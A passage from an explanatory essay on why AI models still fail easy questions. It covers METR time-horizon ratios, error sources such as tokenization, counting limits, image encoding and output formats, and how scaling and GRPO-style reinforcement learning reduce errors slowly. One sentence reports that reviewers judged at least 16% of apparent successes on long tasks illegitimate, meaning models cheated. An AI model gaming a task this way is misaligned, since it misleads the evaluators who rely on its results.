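where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h / 4^(1/β). The ratio between the two horizons is therefore 4^(1/β), which depends only on the steepness. If the ratio grows from model to model, dependable performance is falling behind. If it stays the same, both are growing at the same rate.

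Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for six models, using METR's data file as of 6 October 2026. The last column is the ratio of the two horizons.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 min | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 min | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 min | 10.3 |
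| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 min | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 min | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

Older models fit the same pattern. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes time horizons at 50% and 80% success of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes for GPT-5, a ratio of 5.5, and 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes for o3, a ratio of 4.6. METR calls the two trends very similar.

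Claude Opus 4.6 is the exception. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* found the sudden divergence between its two horizons "pretty weird", since they had historically moved "in lockstep". The divergence may just be noise, as the 95% confidence interval for the model's 50% horizon runs from 5 to 61 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human times for many of these are guesses. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally. Two months later, the ratio between the two horizons was ordinary again for the early Mythos Preview.

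The horizon levels are uncertain in other ways too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor also leaves the ratio of the two horizons unchanged, so the ratio is more trustworthy than either horizon.

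Cheating affects long tasks most. On tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert. This probably inflates the 50% horizon more than the 80% horizon, in which case the true ratio between them is somewhat smaller.

The table also allows a comparison of two real models, Opus 4.5 and the early Mythos Preview. On 49-minute tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time by definition, and the fitted curve for Mythos Preview gives 92%. On 4.9-hour tasks, the figures are 50% and 73%. Performance on the shorter, easier tasks therefore improved less when measured in points (12 versus 23), but more when measured by the share of errors removed (60% versus 47%).

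An 80% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, and its success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. In METR's example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, which is close to its 50% horizon. It always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The curve combines differences between tasks with differences between runs, so it is a better guide to how a model does on easier work than to whether it will repeat a success.

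### A constant factor can still be a large one

If the ratio between the 50% and 80% time horizons is constant, the 80% horizon follows the 50% horizon after a delay. In METR's current fit, horizons double about every 129 days, and a factor of 5.6 is about two and a half doublings. On that trend, a model reaches 80% success on tasks of a given length ten or eleven months after an earlier model reached 50%.

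METR added longer tasks to its suite for its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

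Time horizons may grow more slowly in ordinary work than METR's chart suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of the chart with data OpenAI and Google released on their internal AI use. The extrapolated 80% horizon for September 2026 is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

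Messy real tasks are harder than clean benchmark tasks, which accounts for some of the difference. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of a company's short requests cannot succeed for reasons outside the model, no model will achieve an 80% horizon there, however reliable it becomes.

An 80% success rate is a low standard for easy questions. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend to be similar. If the curve kept its shape, the formula would put the 99% horizon of the early Mythos Preview at roughly three and a half minutes, about 300 times shorter than its 50% horizon. At a doubling time of 129 days, the 99% horizon would then reach any given length almost three years after the 50% horizon did.

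The curve probably does not keep its shape for tasks that short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In that fit, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models are also not much more reliable on a three-minute task than on a half-hour one, so whatever makes them fail on short tasks has little to do with the tasks' length.

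## Where errors on easy questions come from

The source of an error on an easy question largely determines whether the error is random or systematic, and so whether asking the model again will help.

### Variation between runs

Most differences between runs are harmless, but a misread number or a dropped condition early in the reasoning can carry through to the final answer. Even a tiny chance of such an error per token can matter. If each of 2,000 tokens had a one in 100,000 chance of ruining the run, about 2% of runs would fail.

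That is close to Astra's error rate on Humanity's First Exam. But such slips would be spread evenly across the questions, while Astra's errors cluster in a few families of questions. Some questions must therefore bring the model close to a wrong answer far more often than others.

Even at temperature 0, answers can vary because of rounding. Willison, a software developer, highlights Thinking Machines' conclusion that this happens mainly because the batch size changes with the load on the server, which users can't see or control. This differs from the common explanation that parallel processors finish their additions in an unpredictable order. Fixing the random seed, the number that makes a computer's "random" draws repeatable, doesn't help because the seed controls only the sampling, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

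Answers can change even when a server handles one request at a time. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) studied prefix caching, in which a server saves its intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another request begins the same way. An agent worked through 80 tasks with the cache on and again with it off, and its course of action differed in 36.2% of them. When the model's weights (its learned numbers) were stored in four bits each instead of 16 to save memory, the figure was 75.0%. With the cache off, none of 800 repeated runs differed.

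These changes make individual answers less predictable without making the model worse on average. In a simpler test with one reply per task, Patodiya found that caching changed the outcome of some tasks but not overall accuracy. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0. Both results can hold because a score can vary widely between runs while its average stays stable. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), serving software is beginning to include routines that give the same result regardless of the batch, which should remove much of this variation.

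Temperature 0 can also turn random errors into systematic ones. Suppose the answer to the mug question depends on one token, with "five" at a probability of 0.51 and "four", the correct answer, at 0.49. With ordinary sampling, the model is right about half the time. At temperature 0, it answers "five" every time, unless a rounding difference makes "four" the more likely token. If "four" had a probability of 0.9, temperature 0 would remove the error instead.

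### Letters and long counts

Before a language model processes text, software cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with a number. It might cut "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model gets three numbers instead of the letters, and none of the numbers shows how many r's the word contains. To count them, the model must have learned from its training text which letters each token stands for.

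A spelling question therefore tests the model's memory more than its reading. If the model has learned a token's spelling badly, that gap affects every run, so the error is likely to be systematic. A run that first writes the word out one letter at a time is more likely to be right, because each letter is then a separate token.

Counting is difficult for language models even when spelling plays no part. Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, gave models a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a", and asked how many there were. Commas separate the items, so the answer doesn't depend on how the software groups letters into tokens.

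Each round of the test has 16 rows, with lengths chosen at random from a range such as 28 to 36 items. If the error stays below 5%, the next round uses longer rows. Once the model fails a round, further rounds narrow down the length at which it fails. Dai and Fan, the two Stanford University researchers who designed the test, call this length the model's counting capacity. They measured it for more than 100 model variants.

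Every model's counts were almost always exact up to a limit, which was far below the amount of text the model can accept. Beyond that limit, the answers jumped to round numbers rather than missing by one or two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often answered 500, 1,000 or 2,000 when the true count was very different. Across all the models, 500 was the most common guess.

Gemma 3 27B has public weights, so its internal activity can be examined. It first miscounted at 27 items, and as the number of items grew, it settled on answering 60 and later 100. A simple linear formula could recover the count from the model's internal activity while its answers were correct, but stopped working at the length where they became wrong.

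They also copied internal activity from a run on one row into a run on a row of a different length, and the model's answer changed. This suggests that the activity helps produce the answer rather than merely accompanying it. Dai and Fan compare the process to counting on fingers, which stops working when there are more items than fingers.

Reasoning versions of a model often used several times as many tokens as the standard version, but their counting capacity rose only slightly or fell. GPT-5.4 mini also counted less well when it had to solve a reasoning or coding problem at the same time. Keeping a second count interfered less, even though it seems more similar to the original task.

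The length of the row determines whether another attempt helps. Gemma became less likely to give the correct number as the rows approached its counting limit, and beyond the limit the correct number was often no longer its most likely answer. Errors near the limit are therefore probably random. Well past the limit, the attempts may agree on 500 or scatter over several round numbers, but either way the correct count is unlikely to be the most common answer.

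Dai and Fan conclude that language models lack a general ability to follow rules. One kind of task is thin evidence for such a broad conclusion, especially as newer models often count further than older ones. A model that can run code can also count the row with a one-line program. The test also cannot explain why models miscount mugs, since even Gemma's limit is far higher than the number of mugs in the picture.

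### Objects in pictures

When a model counts objects in a picture, the difficulty starts with how the image is encoded. In a typical design, the software divides the image into small squares, and a part of the network called the vision encoder turns each square into a list of numbers. The part that produces text works from these lists. A single mug may extend over several squares, some of which may also contain pieces of other mugs. The lists have no labels marking where one object ends and the next begins, or which of two overlapping objects is in front.

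If the vision encoder loses a detail, further reasoning can't restore it. *Pixels, Patterns, but No Poetry* (2025) tested models on visual tasks that are trivial for people. Results improved quickly with extra training of the vision encoder, but not of the language part. This may be why longer reasoning does so little to reduce visual mistakes, which make up 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam.

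Most questions in Humanity's First Exam are about things that are plainly visible. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) covers what a picture implies, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars or why someone has stopped running after a bus. The benchmark, from the data company Scale AI and its partner Elorian, has 522 open-ended questions on 288 images and 234 video clips. The researchers rejected any question that a close-up of the right spot would answer immediately, which would exclude the mug question. After three rounds of review, 15% of the 3,466 draft questions remained.

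The best model in the paper, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% of the questions correctly, averaged over three attempts at each. Gemini 4 Argon has since taken first place on Scale Labs' leaderboard with 55.4%, a lead well within the margin of error. Twenty people scored 93.1%. Because their answers matched the official ones so often, faulty answer keys can't explain much of the gap between models and people.

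Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 sort 8,573 wrong first attempts from 24 models by cause. In 53% of them, the model had misread something visible, such as the size of an object or the direction it faced. In 41%, it had missed or misread something the scene only implied. In 5%, it had drawn the wrong conclusion from the right facts. These shares are rough because Claude judged each error using only the question, the official answer and the model's answer.

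Different models tend to fail the same question for the same reason. On questions that at least five models got wrong, a median of 80% of those models shared one cause. Part of this agreement is unsurprising, since there are few other ways to get a question about whether something fits wrong. The figure measures agreement between different models, not between repeated runs of one model.

Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It lists six questions on which Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each gave the same wrong answer on all three attempts. One question is whether the chains are bearing the load in a picture of horses pulling ploughs. The chains are taut, but the models described them as slack in all nine answers.

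Coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Nine coin flips all come out wrong once in 512 tries, so guessing would produce about one such case in the whole benchmark, even if every question had only two possible answers. Four of Elorian's six examples have only two possible answers. Elorian chose the examples as illustrations, so they show that such errors exist but not how common they are.

Guo and colleagues also gave Astra the questions without the pictures and clips. It answered 67 of them correctly at least once in three attempts, but only four correctly every time, because it was guessing and its guesses varied. On a question about which side of a player a puck passed, Astra was right on its first attempt without visual input and wrong on all three attempts with it.

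Another look can help if it gives the model new information. The researchers tested four combinations of a model and an agent program, which let the model crop and enlarge the picture, on 387 of the questions. Across the four combinations, wrong first answers fell from 944 to 759, and failures to notice a decisive clue fell from 154 to 110. But errors in which the model mistook objects that overlap in the picture for objects that line up in space barely changed, from 102 to 101, because a close-up adds detail but no information about depth.

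The evidence on reasoning effort is less clear. Astra's accuracy on questions about what had happened before the picture was taken fell by 14 percentage points from one effort setting to the next. But there were only 50 such questions, each attempted once per setting, so the drop amounts to seven answers and may be partly noise.

### Familiar patterns

A model may also miss what is unusual about a question and answer a more familiar one. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of failure with a puzzle called "Alice in Wonderland". Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has two sisters, the answer is three, because Alice is also her brother's sister. It is tempting to answer two, the number of sisters given in the question.

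The researchers made four versions of the puzzle that differed only in the numbers, none of them above seven. They ran each model at least 30 times on each combination of version and prompt style. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was almost never right on one version and almost always right on another. The pattern held whether the prompt encouraged careful thinking or allowed only a number as the answer.

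Models correctly answered three easier questions about the same family, whatever the numbers were. The questions were how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total, which is also the answer to the original puzzle. The models could therefore parse the sentence, add small numbers and count Alice as a girl, which helped to rule out simple explanations for their errors. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models failed to recognise the same problem when its numbers changed. The wrong answers often came with confident and plausible explanations.

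GPT-4 therefore made the error consistently on one version of the puzzle and almost never on another, so changing the numbers could remove the error, but asking the failed version again would not. A test that used only one set of numbers could have shown GPT-4 either always failing this puzzle or always solving it.

The reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini from OpenAI and DeepSeek-R1 were right more often on average than conventional models, but their success still varied strongly between equally difficult versions of the puzzle. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results give little evidence of how often the models of late 2026 would fail. Newer models may also have been trained on the published puzzle, which would make it a poor test of them.

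A question from Humanity's Sixth Sense suggests that something similar still happens in current models. The picture shows several people around a light aircraft in a hangar, and the model has to say whether they are visitors or crew preparing the aircraft. The open access panels point to crew, but Elorian reports that Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered "visitors" on all three attempts. The models may have defaulted to the more familiar scene, or the vision encoder may have missed the panels.

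In another example from Guo and colleagues, a picture shows a robot lying upside down with its wheels in the air, and the question is what would have to happen for it to move by itself. GPT-6 Sol answered that the robot needed power and a program to turn its wheels, which is a reasonable answer for most robots but not for one that is upside down.

*1350张图后 GPT-6 Astra险胜* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, describes a drawing game in which one model draws a word and other models guess it. Models scored between 70 and 87 points on ordinary words, but at most 34 on combinations that go against common sense. Most guesses missed a mouse chasing a cat, and no model recognised a cat cleaning up after a human. Some of these errors may come from the drawings, since models made those too.

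### Unusual output formats

Sometimes the required format of an easy question is harder to get right than the answer. The neon-sign question in Humanity's First Exam asks for a list of colours separated by semicolons. A model could name all five colours correctly but still fail under strict marking because it separated them with commas.

A model has to follow a format instruction at every token, while most of its training text follows more ordinary conventions. Longer answers are therefore more likely to break the instruction somewhere. Suppose a prompt asks for a reply without the letter "e", and each word has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing one. A 200-word reply would then break the rule about 18% of the time. This rule is also harder to follow because the model processes text as tokens, which don't directly show the letters in a word.

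Simple format requirements cause few errors by themselves. Nezhurina and colleagues asked models to give the final answer after a fixed label, and all the models they had chosen could do so. Models seem to make more formatting errors when they fail at the task itself. In the Stanford counting test, 501 of 9,797 outputs, about 5%, did not contain a single valid number, although the prompt asked for one. Some were blank, and others repeated the prompt or contained stray code formatting. Dai and Fan link these failures to the point where a model loses count.

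A format error can be random, such as a stray comma in one reply, or a habit that is likely to recur in most runs, such as adding an explanation when the prompt asks for a number alone. Format errors are easier to handle than other errors because a program can often detect them without knowing the correct answer, then discard the faulty reply and ask again.

### The likely effect of asking again

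The table assumes that the user repeats the same question to the same model.

| Source of error | Type of error | Likely effect of asking again |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and rounding | Mostly random | Usually corrects the error |
| Spelling hidden inside tokens | Probably systematic | Little, unless the new run spells the word out |
| Counting a long row | Random near the model's limit, mostly systematic well beyond it | Helps near the limit only |
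| Misreading a picture | Often systematic, though the share is unknown | Often brings the same answer; cropping and enlarging can reveal missed details but not depth |
| A familiar pattern | Mostly systematic for a given version of the question | Little; different numbers or wording may help |
| An unusual output format | Random for lapses, systematic for habits | Corrects many lapses, especially if a program checks the format |

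## Why scaling and further training remove these errors slowly

Developers can remove errors from the model itself in two main ways. They can scale it up, with more parameters (its learned numbers), more training text and more computation, or they can keep training it after it has learned from general text (post-training). Both reduce errors on easy questions, but each further reduction tends to cost more than the last.

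### The cost of each halving

Suppose a model's error rate falls as a power of the computation C that its developer spends on training:

error = a × C^(−α)

The constant a sets the level of the error rate, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls as compute grows. To divide the error rate by r, a developer must multiply compute by r^(1/α). With an illustrative exponent of 0.3, halving the error rate takes about 10 times as much compute, and cutting it tenfold takes about 2,000 times as much. These multiples change greatly with the exponent.

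| Exponent α | Compute needed to halve errors | Compute needed to cut errors tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 2,000 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |

If the error rate falls as a power law in compute, going from 20% errors to 10% takes the same multiple of compute as going from 2% to 1%. But the second step starts from much more compute, so it requires a much larger increase.

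Lowering the error rate takes even more compute if scaling cannot remove some of the errors, such as those caused by mistakes in a test's answer key. Suppose a model has a 2% error rate, of which 0.5 percentage points are permanent. To reach 1%, the developer has to cut the other 1.5 points to 0.5. At an exponent of 0.3, that takes about 39 times the compute, rather than the 10 times needed if scaling could reduce all the errors.

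### How well the power law fits

The well-established power law describes a model's *loss*, which is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the token that actually comes next in a text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most common formula as L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data and e is a floor on the loss. The paper calls reliably predicting task performance from scale an open challenge.

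Researchers disagree about the shape of the scaling curve for task performance. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) describes one earlier study that found an S-shaped curve for accuracy on two large test collections, and another that found a power law between loss and task performance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. It also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

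Whether the curve is an S-curve or a power law may matter less at high accuracy. If the S-curve is logistic in the logarithm of compute and levels off at 100%, error near the top approximately follows a power law in compute. The exponent is a harder problem because nobody has a reliable estimate of it for easy questions.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports the accuracy of five Llama 3 models on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The error rate was 78.4% for the model with 1 billion parameters and 31.7% for the one with 405 billion, a 2.5-fold reduction for 405 times as many parameters. If the error rate follows a power law, the exponent is about 0.15, so halving the error rate takes roughly 100 times as many parameters. This estimate is crude because parameters are not the same as compute, the five models come from two releases, and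 many of the questions are hard.

An average error rate can also fall slowly because a few questions keep it high. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined this effect in repeated attempts at the same tasks. On any one task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But the average of that chance over many tasks falls more slowly, as a power law, because a small share of tasks with extremely low success rates comes to account for most of it. The result concerns more attempts rather than larger models, but the same arithmetic would apply to scaling if models improve far more slowly on some questions than on others. The clustering of Astra's errors in a few families suggests that they do.

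Scaling may also change the type of error that remains. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and judged difficulty by the length of the largest model's reasoning. On easy questions, random error fell faster with size than systematic error. On the hardest questions, the trend was the reverse, though noisier. A larger model therefore makes fewer mistakes on easy questions, but a larger share of those mistakes are systematic, and voting cannot correct them.

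This evidence comes from one family of fairly small models. Faulty questions in MMLU may also explain part of the trend, because they can make correct answers look like systematic errors.

### Why easy questions teach so little

Reinforcement learning improves reasoning more than any other part of post-training. The model attempts a question, a program marks the answer, and training makes the steps that led to good answers more probable. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) as the main method for this kind of training.

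GRPO has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers within the group. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If seven answers out of eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about +0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the model.

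For a question with success rate p and a group of G answers, the chance of such a unanimous group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

Bay and Yearick also prove that when k of the G answers are correct, the strength of the update is proportional to √(k(G − k)) / G, which is greatest when half the answers are correct. The table applies both formulas to groups of eight answers. Its last column assumes their simplified case, in which a single number controls the success rate on each question.

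| Success rate p | Groups with at least one right and one wrong answer | Average strength of the update, compared with p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 57.0% | 45% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 5.6% |
| 0.999 | 0.8% | 0.6% |

Training has less effect on a model's answers to a question as the model gets better at it. A question the model answers correctly 99% of the time contributes about one-eighteenth as much to training as one it answers correctly half the time.

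Larger groups help, but they take much more compute. A group needs about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of containing an error at p = 0.99, and about 3,000 at p = 0.999, whereas developers commonly use 8 or 16. However they group the answers, the model has to generate 1/(1 − p) of them on average for each error it makes, so when the error rate falls tenfold, finding an error takes ten times as many answers.

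Mistakes in marking also matter more as p approaches 1. If the marking program wrongly rejects one correct answer in 500, then at p = 0.999 it marks about two correct answers wrong for every real error, and training responds to both in the same way.

Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, to estimate how many groups of eight answers would be unanimous and so provide no training signal. Their estimate was 44%, which includes problems that are too hard as well as too easy.

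### Recipes that skip solved questions

Many training recipes leave out the unanimous groups. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, popularized this practice as *dynamic sampling*. The training program discards every question whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and draws new questions until the batch is full. The developers had noticed that the share of all-correct groups kept rising during training, so fewer and fewer questions in each batch had any effect.

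Dynamic sampling, the last of several changes, raised the score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. This was the largest gain from any single change. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, still recommends it as the one idea to take from DAPO for mathematics, but notes that generating the discarded answers takes computation.

The discarded groups would have had no effect anyway, so skipping them harms easy questions only indirectly, by letting other questions take their place. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter biases training towards a narrow band of medium difficulty. The filter does nothing for questions that are still too hard, and it keeps no signal for those the model can already solve.

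Dynamic sampling has done less well in other tests. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), which used groups of eight, accuracy peaked at around step 75, after which the model improved less with the filter than without it. Neither result establishes how the filter affects accuracy on easy questions, because a model can gain eight points on AIME and still make the same rare mistakes in simple arithmetic.

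The formulas also suggest why success rates might settle just below 100%. Training on hard questions may disturb the model's answers to easy ones. If p falls from 0.999 to 0.95, about a third of groups of eight contain an error again, and the training pushes p back up. As p recovers, fewer groups contain an error, so the push weakens. This kind of reinforcement learning can stop accuracy on an easy question from falling much, but it does very little to remove the last errors.

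### Training for consistency

A different training objective could change how much each question counts. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average of p, the success rate on each question, so a small increase in p counts equally whatever the question. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead maximises the average logarithm of p, so the same increase counts more where p is low. Other researchers train directly for pass@k. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) describes a growing focus on this objective, chiefly because it keeps the model's attempts varied.

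The slope of each objective shows how much a small increase in p is worth on a given question.

| Objective | Slope at p = 0.1 | Slope at p = 0.5 | Slope at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithm of p | 10 | 2 | 1.01 |
| pass@4 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.000004 |
| pass^4 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Both alternatives favour hard questions. Pass@4 barely increases as p rises above 0.99, because four attempts already almost always include a correct one. Only pass^4 increases more with the last percentage point of p than with earlier ones.

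It is unclear whether training directly for pass^k would make models more reliable in practice. The objective could multiply the weight of an easy question by at most k. At p = 0.999, a group of eight answers would still contain no error more than 99% of the time, and a larger weight has no effect on these groups because they give no training signal. Developers would probably also have to search for questions on which the model occasionally fails, or write new ones.

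### Reinforcement learning as a substitute for voting

If a model answers a question correctly in 80% of runs, a majority vote among many runs is almost always correct. Reinforcement learning can achieve the same result by raising the share of runs that are correct. If that share reaches 99%, a single run is about as reliable as a vote among many runs of the old model, and each answer costs no more than before.

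A model has room for this kind of improvement if it often succeeds but not every time. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026) measured this in a model that plans physical tasks, before reinforcement learning. On two test sets, at least one of ten runs succeeded on 97% and 99% of tasks (pass@10), while a single run succeeded about 85% and 91% of the time. All ten runs succeeded on only 61% and 76% of tasks. The developers treat the gap between the single-run rate and pass@10 as reliability that training could recover.

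*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on factual questions. After training, one or two runs were as likely to include the correct answer as 16 or 32 runs had been before. This improvement in pass@k means that correct answers became much more probable, though not necessarily the most common.

The 2024 DeepSeekMath paper, which introduced GRPO, had already attributed the benefit of reinforcement learning largely to making correct answers more probable when they were already among the model's likely answers. *Test-time reinforcement learning*, a method from 2025, uses majority voting in place of an answer key. The model answers a question many times, and the training rewards each run that agrees with the majority.

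Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer works well on questions it usually gets right, but reinforces systematic errors. If a model counts five mugs in 70% of runs and four, the correct number, in 30%, the training rewards "five" and penalises "four". What the model learns from other questions might still correct the count.

With an answer key, reinforcement learning can correct this error. At p = 0.3, about 94% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers, and the training favours the right ones even when they are the minority, which voting cannot do. This advantage disappears when correct answers are very rare. At p = 0.01, only 7.7% of groups contain a correct answer, so most are entirely wrong and give the training no contrast to learn from, just as most are entirely right at p = 0.99. The training also needs similar questions with reliable answers, and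 developers cannot supply them for every odd picture or puzzle that users will think of.

Reinforcement learning therefore removes many of the errors that voting would have corrected but leaves many of the systematic ones, so voting helps less as training improves.

### Is there a safe range of easy questions?

A user might accept occasional errors on hard questions if the model never failed below a certain difficulty. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for such a threshold in 32 models from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and the open BLOOM family. The most powerful was GPT-4.

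The questions covered addition, anagrams, the sizes and locations of cities, science, and reformatting information. The researchers asked each question in 15 natural wordings. They rated its difficulty from 0 to 100 as the percentage of ordinary people they would expect to fail it, and sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant reply declines to answer or does not address the question.

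Larger models and those with more post-training gave more correct answers and were less sensitive to wording. But most of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even on the easiest questions. Only GPT-4 came close to eliminating errors on easy questions, and only in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

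The models also declined less often. Early models often produced text that didn't answer the question, which users could easily recognise as a failure. Later models mostly gave plausible wrong answers instead, and GPT-4 hardly ever avoided a question. People checking the answers often accepted wrong ones, even on easy questions. Only easy additions and anagrams across a wider range of difficulty were reasonably safe from this.

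Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers caused some of this by adding harder training material and penalising answers that sounded uncertain. Their difficulty scale needs careful interpretation, however, because it reflects what non-experts can do. A question about the largest city within 27 km of Toronto scores 92 out of 100 for difficulty. Failing the easier geography questions is therefore much less serious than failing to unscramble "efe", which scores 18.

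These models are old by the standards of late 2026. The study excluded models that reason at length or use tools, and the researchers acknowledge that those may behave differently. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later showed similar failures in o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B in an online collection of examples. The examples are anecdotal, so they show that such failures continued but not how often they occurred.

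In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues measured difficulty differently. They had GPT-4o rate each question from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. For each scale, they kept only the questions that scored at least as high on that scale as on any other, and fitted a curve of success against difficulty for each of 15 models. A model's *ability* on a scale is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time.

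Such a curve can improve by shifting to the right, so that the model solves harder questions, or by starting higher, so that the model fails less often on the easiest ones. The researchers suggest reading the starting point as a kind of base reliability that does not depend on the question's demands. It was often far below 100% for early models because they could not follow instructions well enough to answer even trivial questions. This problem was less common in more capable models.

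So the starting point did improve, which weakens the 2024 conclusion. But the new study cannot show whether the best models reached 99% or 99.9%, because no question in it has a difficulty of 0 on every scale and the start of each curve is therefore an extrapolation. Zhou and colleagues also note that some questions have wrong labels, which stop scores from reaching 100%. The most accurate model in the study was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, so Humanity's First Exam gives better evidence for current models. None of the 18 models was completely reliable on its easy questions.

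Ability grew more slowly at the largest sizes. In both model families that allowed the comparison, moving from the second-largest model to the largest brought clearly smaller gains than earlier increases in size on nearly every ability scale.

### Narrow fixes and new errors

When a model's embarrassing mistake spreads online, its developer can add similar examples to the training data. This may correct the model's answer to the published question without correcting the underlying weakness. GPT-4's success on the "Alice in Wonderland" puzzle depended on which small numbers the question contained, so a fix for one version might not have helped with another.

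*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) counts a model as reliable on a prompt only if it succeeds on all ten closely related versions of it. For instructions about the number of words, GPT-5 fell from 96.0% on the ordinary measure to 88.0% on this stricter one, while Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40.0%. The drops were much smaller for simple formatting instructions. The study did not involve training the models on particular failures, so it is only indirect evidence about fixes, but it does show that a developer who tests a fix on one wording can easily overestimate how well it works.

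Further training can also introduce errors. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after training them to respond more warmly. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The relative increase averaged about 60% and was largest on the tasks where the original models had made the fewest errors.

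This was an experiment, not a comparison of commercial releases, but companies do adjust the tone of their models. A new version can be better on average and still fail a question that the previous version always answered correctly. A business that depends on correct answers to particular easy questions therefore has to retest them after each update.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

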